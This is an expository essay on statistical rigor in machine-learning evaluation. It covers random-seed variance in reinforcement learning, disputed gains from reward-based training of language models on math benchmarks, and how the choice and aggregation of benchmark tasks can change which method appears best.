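Seeds matter especially in reinforcement learning, because chance affects which actions a program tries and therefore what data it learns from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the algorithm TRPO to train a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same settings and different seeds. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t test gave $p = 0.0016$, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large difference only 0.16% of the time. But there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look very different by luck. The experiment therefore shows that averages of five runs can differ this much by chance, but not how often they do. According to *How Many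 Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem more systematically. Most papers still used 3 to 10 runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small sets of these runs at random to see what scores a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary was the median score across the games. Agarwal and colleagues found that measuring it takes closer to 50–100 runs than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough, and 50–100 is more than most projects can manage. Their data also suggested that the algorithm DER might be better than another, OTR, although the published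 medians had implied the reverse.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals and a more stable summary, the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Some misleading comparisons had causes other than chance. The published results for another algorithm, CURL, used the highest scores during training instead of the scores at the end. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

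### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Standard advice now includes repeating runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that "a single lucky seed is not evidence." According to the author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), papers should report error bars or significance tests for the main results and state which source of variation these capture. In *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to choose the number of repetitions and benchmarks to suit the planned statistical analysis. They also warn against using "our method is better" as a hypothesis, because it is often too vague to test.

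Some researchers follow such advice. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, reports interquartile means with confidence intervals. But Oh (2026) says in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that rigorous reporting of uncertainty is still rare. The exceptions include Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes, and FEV-Bench, a forecasting benchmark whose intervals show that the top models are often too close to tell apart.

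Practice also varies widely within a single field. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) listed how the developers of 21 language models had measured scores on AIME, a 30-question mathematics exam on which the same model's score can vary by many points between seeds. Seven of the models had answered each question 64 times and three only once. Those three used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, which makes a single attempt more reliable. Even 64 attempts by one trained model do not measure how the score would change if the developers trained the model again.

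### Significant, important and general

With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose researchers train methods A and B 1,000 times each. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and A's average is 0.05 points higher. The standard error of the difference is $0.5\sqrt{2/1000} = 0.022$ points, so the gap is more than two standard errors and counts as significant. But A would beat B in only about 53% of comparisons between single runs, and few users would notice the difference. For this reason, Bouthillier and colleagues require a result to be meaningful as well as significant. Agarwal and colleagues avoid significance tests and prefer to report the size of an improvement with an interval around it.

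The size of improvement that matters depends on its use, and no statistical test can determine it. In the optimizer comparisons, for example, a tiny difference in loss could correspond to a large difference in computation.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Demšar imagines two algorithms compared on 1,000 datasets, where A wins every time but never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of these wins but not all 1,000, so researchers who count only significant wins discard useful evidence.

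A significant win on one benchmark does not make a win on another more certain. Henderson and colleagues also compared TRPO with another algorithm, DDPG, on several simulated robots and reported 95% confidence intervals. On HalfCheetah, DDPG averaged 5,037 points (3,664 to 6,574) and TRPO about 1,250 (999 to 1,464). On Swimmer, a robot that moves through fluid, TRPO averaged 214 (141 to 287) and DDPG 31 (21 to 46). The two algorithms' intervals do not overlap on either robot, yet DDPG won on HalfCheetah and TRPO won on Swimmer. Running more seeds on HalfCheetah would have made DDPG's lead there more certain, but it would not have helped predict the result on Swimmer.

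The Wilcoxon and Friedman tests can support conclusions about other datasets, but only if the datasets in the table resemble a random sample of the problems the claim covers. No standard error accounts for how researchers chose those datasets.

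## A disputed case, reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models

In 2025, researchers proposed many variants of a training method that rewards language models for correct answers, and compared the variants mostly on a few mathematics tests. Others soon found that some reported gains shrank under a different evaluation, and that even random rewards could produce large gains. Researchers still disagree about why.

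The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, starts from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In a popular version called GRPO, answer $i$ gets the weight

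$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to the same question. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

Interest in reinforcement learning for reasoning grew quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Mathematics suited this research because a program can check the answers. Two common tests were MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the 30-question AIME exam. Many groups also started from the same freely available Qwen models, so it was easy to put scores from different papers side by side, even when the groups had tested their models differently.

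### How much the scores depend on the evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A standard deviation of 15 points is hardly possible on AIME, because even a model with a 50% chance on each of 30 questions would have a standard deviation of only 9. The 15-point figure is probably the spread between the lowest and highest runs. In their later results, the standard deviations reach 8.9 points on AIME 2024 and are mostly below 2 on MATH-500.

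Other choices also changed the scores. Average accuracy varied by up to 15 points with the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on different computer clusters, its score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points. Evaluation programs differ in how they phrase the question and find the final answer in the text. Two of them produced the same score for one model but 22.2% and 17.7% for another, although with three runs each, chance could explain that gap. Scores also fell when a length limit cut answers short.

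Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models in a single setup, using the best temperature for each model. They ran AIME ten times and MATH-500 three times. The table gives some of the average accuracies.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| – with reinforcement learning (Open-RS3) | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
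| – with reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| – with reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| – Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| – with supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models that started from R1-Distill 1.5B, they considered only DeepScaleR a robust success. They may have been too strict with another, STILL-3. It averaged 34.7% on AIME 2024, 6 points above its starting model. That lead is about 2.6 standard errors, counting only random variation in the answers. On AIME 2025, its lead was 1.7 points.

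Reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more. Oat-Zero, a version trained this way, gained 15 points on MATH-500 but still scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Its 7-point gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign of overfitting to the older tests.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, had better results. OpenThinker gained about 18 points on both AIME exams. Its successor, OpenThinker2, did much better on AIME but scored only 81.6% on MATH-500. OpenThinker learned from solutions written by R1, a much stronger model, while reinforcement learning used only the correct final answers, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation is the better algorithm when both have the same information. Each row of the table also comes from a single training run.

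### Starting models with low scores

In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most had scored their starting models too low. (Prabhu also worked on the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues.) One paper reported 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% in the re-evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low scores came from unsuitable prompts and temperatures, length limits, and grading programs that failed to recognize correct answers in an unexpected format. In quite a few cases, the score reported after training was lower than the starting model's corrected score.

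They compared published numbers and did not rerun the models. One reader objected that a better evaluation might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. In the paper with the 49.4% starting score, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, to 78.5%. The real gain was 14.2 points if only the starting score was too low, but still 29.1 if both scores were too low by the same amount. The second case seems unlikely, because the trained model's true score would then be 93.4%, far above the 82.9% of Qwen's instruction-tuned version. The gain was therefore probably smaller than reported, but finding out how much smaller would require testing both models in the same setup.

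Chandak and colleagues agreed that such a test would be better, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not available. The reader concluded only that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims. A comparison of published numbers can't show that the claims are false.

Some of Chandak and colleagues' comparisons also mixed test conditions. Qwen's official scores come from prompts that include a few worked examples, which some of the papers may not have used. Chandak and colleagues reply that if training improves reasoning, it should at least raise scores more than adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

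Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran part of the missing experiment by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without its chat template, a set of markers that presents the question as part of a conversation. The starting model had not learned to use the template and scored much lower with it. Reinforcement learning with the template raised the score to roughly what the starting model achieved without it. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from learning to use the template.

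### Why random rewards raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, the paper with the 49.4% starting score, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model had often given | 24.1 |
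| Nothing in particular (a coin toss for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The useless rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, and often made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two methods from other papers that need little or no labeled data. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others, so results from Qwen models alone would have made the methods look more general than they were.

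A low starting score explains part of the result. If the starting model's true score was 64.3% and the final score was accurate, the coin toss added 6.5 points instead of 21.4. Prompts alone could produce similar gains. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," it scored 64.4% without training. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points. The model could evidently solve many more problems than it did with the default prompt.

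Python mattered because the model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Code was not the only useful habit, since the model still improved on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

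Random rewards favor no answer over any other, so it is less obvious how they could change the model's habits. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the probability of a word. With a typical limit, the algorithm stops pushing a word up once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. Random rewards push words up and down equally on average, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare words, so the model drifts toward what it already tended to write. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, although some runs improved by chance.

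Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blame the algorithm, but they doubt that random rewards reliably help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, follow the expected reward more closely, and under random rewards their scores stayed flat. PPO and GRPO changed the scores considerably, and GRPO raised them with one seed and lowered them with another. They then tested GRPO on a non-language choice between two equally good options, and it drifted toward whichever was more likely at the start. Shao and colleagues had more consistent results on mathematics. The model gained 15 to 20 points with each of the four random reward probabilities they tried, from 0.1% to 70%.

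Wu and colleagues favor another explanation, contamination, meaning the model had seen the test questions during its earlier training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |
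| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, but to only 2% of the shortened problems from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. This is strong evidence that it had memorized much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues then trained it on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before. Its performance improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

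The arithmetic experiment doesn't fully separate contamination from the other explanations, because habits that help with long calculations may not help with word problems. *Spurious Rewards* offers somewhat more direct evidence. On AIME 2025, whose questions were too new for the models to have seen, the useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, compared with gains of about 10 on AIME 2024. This fits contamination, but it is not conclusive because each exam has only 30 questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that retrieve memorized answers. But it assumes that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterward had leaked into its training data, which is part of what is in dispute.

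Contamination is unlikely to explain all the gains from correct rewards. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on Minerva from 17.3% to 34.4%, even though the model could complete almost none of that test's problems from memory.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rejects both contamination and clipping as complete explanations. Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping provides no useful learning signal and mainly makes a model's answers less varied, which may help or hurt. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. The Llama result is stronger evidence against contamination as the full explanation, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and could share its contamination. The Llama result conflicts with the earlier failures on Llama, possibly because Chen and colleagues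 included models that had already learned from a stronger one.

These explanations can all be partly right. Clipping may push a model toward its existing habits, which for Qwen include writing code and recalling memorized solutions, and both help on MATH-500. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out useful reasoning the model had already learned, but they left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, they name clipping as the mechanism and write that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

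### Which variants held up

No variant has beaten GRPO across models and tasks in the controlled comparisons so far, though some individual techniques help in particular settings. The variants are often closely related. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, three of them differ in how they treat the standard deviation of the rewards for a question. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, it is

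$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

GRPO's update is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards for a question's answers. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and gives relatively less weight to very easy and very hard questions. With 8 answers per question, a question with one right answer counts 66% as much as a question with four right answers in GRPO, and 44% as much in Dr. GRPO. Among other changes, DAPO discards questions for which $\sigma$ is zero.

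Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tricks or Traps?*, tested such changes one at a time in the same software. They measured accuracy on six mathematics tests, using base and "aligned" (further trained) Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it helped little or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions | Base models | – |
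| Leaving out the standard deviation | Easy training questions | Hard training questions |
| Raising the upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models |
| Giving every word equal weight, instead of every answer | Base models | Aligned models |
| Ignoring answers that exceed the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens |

Liu and colleagues combined the first and fourth techniques into a method called Lite PPO, which outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. Their result is good evidence that DAPO's extra parts are not always worth having. It is weaker evidence for Lite PPO, because they chose its two parts using the same models and tests they then used for the comparison. Their published configuration lists only one training seed, and they warn that the conclusions may not apply to other model families.

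Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, covered more algorithms, though most learn from pairs of better and worse answers instead of from checks on newly generated ones. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a version of GRPO scored highest with 1.5-billion-parameter models, at 58.0%, which was 3.6 points above supervised fine-tuning. On the harder MATH test it came fourth of five, but all five methods were within 0.54 points of each other. That is less than the standard error of a single score on the test's 5,000 problems, so the order means little. Li also ran 20 variants of DPO, one of the methods that use pairs, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than the original DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons.

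Li reports that the rankings reversed with model size. SimPO, another method that uses pairs, was the worst of the five at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. At the larger size, it scored 85.8% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. But these scores count an answer only if it is in a specified format. With a more flexible way of finding the answer, SimPO's score was 4.9 points lower and that of supervised fine-tuning was 3.9 points higher, leaving a gap of only 0.6 points. Li also used the same learning rate for all the methods, which may not have suited them equally, as in the optimizer comparisons. Li did not test any version of GRPO on the larger models, so the reversal doesn't show whether GRPO keeps its lead.

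Repeated runs can also mislead when software ignores the seed, as Li's did in some experiments because of a bug. Runs that should have differed were identical, so the variation appeared to be zero. Li fixed the bug and reran many of the experiments. The standard deviation for DPO on the 3-billion-parameter model was then 2 points.

Some later papers compare variants under the same conditions. In *TTVS* (2026), GRPO and DAPO both scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, which is 11 of 30 problems. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, training each with three seeds. With every seed, Cue-GRPO solved more AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. With a single attempt per problem, it was 1 point ahead with the seed used in the main experiment and slightly behind with the other two.

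## How the choice of tasks decides the winner

Researchers often combine several benchmarks into a suite and rank methods by their average score. A different but equally reasonable choice of tasks can produce a different winner, even if every method was tuned fairly and every score is exact.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 language models using their results on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. The top three varied even more, with almost 60 different lists across the 70 sets.

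One of the six winners may have come first most of the time, since the count doesn't show how often each won. About 49 models never came first, whichever four tasks were chosen. Many of the models were variants of one architecture with small changes, such as a different activation function, so some of the changes in first place were probably between models of nearly equal quality.

Dehghani and colleagues found similar disagreement in three other suites:

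- The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark has 19 image tasks. They ranked 32 models by each task and compared the result with the ranking from the full suite. The rank correlation averaged about 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and it was negative for some tasks.
- Long Range Arena compares efficient language-model architectures on long inputs. Four different models were best on at least one of five tasks, and the overall winner was not among them. Leaving out either of two tasks changed the overall winner, to a different model each time.
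- RL Unplugged includes 46 Atari games. The mean and the median score across games ranked seven reinforcement learning methods differently. A few games dominate the mean, such as Atlantis, where programs score orders of magnitude higher than people.

A suite can also favor one kind of method because its tasks are alike. Nearly all the tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve judging how two pieces of text are related. Dehghani and colleagues point out that such tasks suit networks that process both texts together, and that other equally plausible tasks might have encouraged other designs.

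### What an average can hide

Suppose that two methods have these accuracies on five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (%) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 95 | 75.0 |
| Method B (%) | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 80 | 73.6 |
| A's lead (points) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 15 | 1.4 |

A has the higher mean and would appear in bold, but it loses four of the five tasks. Oh proposes three checks for such cases, which need only the scores already in the table. Let $\delta_i$ be A's lead on task $i$, $k$ the number of tasks, $\bar\delta$ the average lead and $s_\delta$ the standard deviation of the leads. The effect size compares the average lead with its variation from task to task:

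$$d = \frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta}.$$

The win rate is the share of tasks on which A is ahead:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } \delta_i > 0}{k}.$$

The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks that somebody would have to remove for A to lose its lead:

$$\mathrm{BP} = \frac{1}{k}\min\Big\{|S| : \sum_{i \notin S}\delta_i \le 0\Big\},$$

where $S$ is the set of removed tasks. To find it, one removes the tasks on which A does best, one after another, until its lead is gone.

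In the example, the standard deviation of the leads is 7.6 points, so the effect size is 1.4/7.6, or 0.18. The win rate is 1/5. The breakdown point is also 1/5, because without the fifth task A averages 70% and B averages 72%.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the effect size is at most 0.2, the win rate at most 0.6, or the breakdown point at most 0.2. The example fails all three checks, the first only narrowly. The usual formula for a sample's standard deviation divides by $k-1$. Dividing by $k$ instead would give an effect size of 0.21, which passes.

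Oh applied these checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair of the top 20 models on eight of them and every pair of all 14 models on the two time-series leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Subject | Tasks | Fragile comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions for language models | 57 | 39 |
| Open VLM | Questions about images | 29 | 42 |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 44 |
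| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46 |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54 |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables | 13 | 58 |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table rows into several classes | 8 | 59 |
| TabArena, binary | Sorting table rows into two classes | 30 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75 |

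On six of the ten leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons were fragile, and about 52% were fragile overall. The ten leaderboards are not fully independent, since three come from TabArena and two from TSFM-Bench. The two TSFM-Bench leaderboards used the same models and data and differed only in how they measured error. Squaring the errors gives more weight to large ones, so a single unusual dataset can dominate the average. The 72 forecasting tasks also come from only 18 datasets, because Oh counted each forecast length as a separate task.

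Fragile comparisons were most common among the best models. On HELM MMLU, 53% of the pairs in the top 10 were fragile, compared with 20% of the pairs in the top 60. This is expected, since the top models tend to have similar scores, but claims about the state of the art depend on these comparisons.

The three properties overlap considerably, though Oh describes them as independent. If A's leads on many tasks were normally distributed, a win rate above 0.6 would require an effect size above about 0.25, and a breakdown point above 0.2 would require one above about 0.35. The breakdown point would then be the strictest check, and comparisons did fail it most often on eight of the ten leaderboards. This may explain why lowering the win-rate threshold to 0.5 barely changed the results, with fragility rates still ranging from 35% to 75%.

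### When the average is the right measure

One reply to Oh is that people who use these models just want the one that does best on average. Oh accepts that a mean score helps them find a good model, but denies that it justifies claiming that one model is generally better than another.

How well the mean suits a user depends on how closely the suite's mix of tasks matches the user's own. In the example, A has the higher average whenever the fifth task makes up more than 2/17 (about 12%) of the work, and equal weights give that task 20%. A company that splits its work equally among the five tasks is therefore better off with A, while one that rarely does the fifth is better off with B. Similarly, Oh notes that someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its average on MMLU's 57 subjects may end up with a model that is weak in chemistry.

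The mean also counts a point on every task equally. Dehghani and colleagues question this because tasks differ in difficulty, in the score from guessing, and in the room left for improvement. Two tasks may also use the same images, which gives those images double weight. Researchers can average related tasks first, or use a geometric mean, which depends on the ratios between scores. They can also average each method's rank instead of its scores. Each of these rules fixes one problem, but none can determine how much each task should matter to a given user.

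### Picking datasets that favor a method

Researchers who choose their own datasets can make a method look better than it is, even unintentionally. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on more than a dozen common datasets and looked for small subsets on which each method ranked highly. Papers introducing such methods typically used three to six datasets. With four well-chosen datasets, 6 of the 13 methods could come first and 10 could reach the top three; with three, those numbers rose to 7 and 12.

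Informer and TCN, two neural networks, each ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Someone could still present Informer as the best method on five datasets, and TCN on six. ETS, a classical method based on exponential smoothing, was steadier. It shared the best median rank with NHITS, a newer neural network, although ETS ranked twelfth on one dataset.

These figures show what a determined researcher could do rather than usual practice. Roque and colleagues counted a method as a possible winner if it ranked first on even one set of datasets, and there are hundreds of ways to choose four datasets. They also use "cherry-picking" for random selections that are unrepresentative, so their use of the term doesn't imply dishonesty.

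*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that hand-picking datasets can make a bad method look good. It introduces a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every time series and compares the rest. It then reports 20 datasets from the archive on which this method beats the baseline, although the method is clearly not a good idea across the full archive.

A researcher can make one of two equally good methods look better by choosing which results to report. On 85 datasets, each method would win about 42, and the researcher could report 20 of one method's wins. If the 20 datasets had been chosen in advance, the chance of that method winning on all of them would be about one in a million, so a significance test would strongly support the false conclusion that it is better. The archive's maintainers mention a paper that used 48 "small-scale" datasets out of the 85 in the archive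 at the time. They don't allege any wrongdoing, but note that outsiders have almost no way to tell whether such a choice was made before or after the results were known.

### Treating tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares combining the results of many tasks to an election in which the models are the candidates and the tasks are the voters. Some suites, such as GLUE, average the scores. Others, such as HELM, use only each task's ranking of the models and count how often each model beats another. By that count, B would beat A in the example above.

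Rankings have a problem of their own, because adding a weak model can change the order of the models above it. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models, X, Y and Z, and nine tasks. A fourth model, W, then joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Without W, X and Y are tied with 10 pairwise wins each. Adding W gives Y 19 wins and X 16, because Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six. Yet the order of X, Y and Z on each task has not changed. The AlgoPerf scores described earlier can shift in a similar way when a new method is added.

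No voting rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order, no rule for combining the rankings into one can meet all three of these modest conditions: if every voter prefers X to Y, the combined ranking must put X above Y; no single voter may always decide the result; and the order of X and Y must depend only on how the voters rank those two.

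The theorem doesn't cover suites that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested how easily their rankings change. They first measured diversity, the extent to which tasks disagree about the models:

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of models, and $\Sigma$ is found by adding up each model's ranks and summing the squared differences of these totals from their average. $W$ is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

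They then replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This should shrink the gaps between models on that task by the same proportion, which keeps the task's ranking the same but reduces its influence on the average. In the five-task example, randomizing half of the answers in the fifth task would cut A's lead on that task from 15 points to 7.5, and B would move ahead overall. They used a program to search for the mixture of noise that changed each suite's ranking the most.

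The more diverse a suite was, the more its ranking could change. When Zhang and Hardt added noise to seven suites that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96. For eleven suites that use rankings, where they added weaker models instead, it was 0.61. Noise swapped 12% of the pairs in SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13, and 54% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82 and includes tasks ranging from common sense to mathematics.

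These are worst cases, because the program could randomize up to 99% of a task's answers, which practically removes the task from the suite. When at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. Part of the trade-off is arithmetic, since no change of weights can put B ahead of A if A leads on every task. A suite can always gain stability by repeating one task many times, but it would then measure only that task.

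Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, are more optimistic, because real results may not include every possible combination of rankings. They treated metrics as the voters, though the same approach works for tasks. On the formal logic questions in HELM MMLU, three models ranked as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
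| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Circles cannot arise if the rankings are "single-peaked." Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric's ranking is highest at one point and falls as you move away from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and 1,426 (41%) met this condition for every subject. Researchers can therefore test whether a single ranking makes sense for their results before they publish one.

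### Whether more tasks would help

Oh rejects the explanation that unstable rankings come from having too few tasks, mainly because tasks in the same suite often share sources and design choices and so provide less evidence than their number suggests. Oh also recalculated the HELM MMLU results with random subsets of the 57 subjects, and the share of fragile comparisons rose from 30% with 7 subjects to 39% with all 57.

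That experiment can't settle the question. Oh chose the winner of each comparison by its average on the same subjects used for the checks, which makes small suites look better than they are. In a suite with one task, for example, the winner always has a win rate of 100%, and only removing that task can eliminate its lead. The checks also describe how A's lead varies from task to task. Adding tasks would not change that variation, but it would make the average lead more certain. The standard error of the average lead is $s_\delta/\sqrt{k}$ if the tasks are independent draws from one population. With five tasks like those in the example, it is 3.4 points, more than twice A's lead of 1.4. With 500 such tasks, it would be 0.34 points, which would leave little doubt that A has the higher average, even though A would still lose about four tasks in five.

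Other evidence suggests that testing on more tasks helps identify the method with the best average performance. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong forecasting method as the best by about 40%.

Which tasks researchers add also matters. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for small sets of datasets that reproduce the ranking of methods from a large collection. One of their procedures describes each dataset by simple statistics, starts with an unusual one, and repeatedly adds the dataset least similar to those already chosen. The procedure never uses the scores of the methods being compared, so a researcher who follows it can't pick datasets because a favorite method does well on them.

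On 112 time-series datasets and 35 methods, the best procedure for selecting datasets needed only five to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Random selection also did fairly well, with an average correlation of about 0.92 over sets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with 0.95 for the best procedure. In recommender systems, no procedure was reliably better than random selection at preserving the order of the methods. An experiment with artificial data suggests a reason, because the procedure worked well when the statistics it used reflected the differences that affect the methods' ranks, but lost most of its advantage when they were mostly noise.

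A set of datasets can largely preserve the overall order of methods and still put the wrong one first. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which by its usual definition is 1 if the true leader comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. On 57 language tasks, the procedure that best preserved the overall order averaged about 0.44, while random selection averaged 0.64. A high rank correlation mostly shows that good methods stay above bad ones, which is easier than finding the best of several good methods.

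Even a perfect match with the full collection would be a match only with the datasets that people happened to collect.

### When tasks disagree for a reason

A third reply is that disagreement between tasks can show when each method works. *GENEB* (2026) compares models of DNA and other genetic sequences on 100 tasks. The model with the most wins was best on only 20 of them, and 15 other models shared the remaining 80. A biologist with a particular task would learn more from the scores on similar tasks than from the overall ranking.

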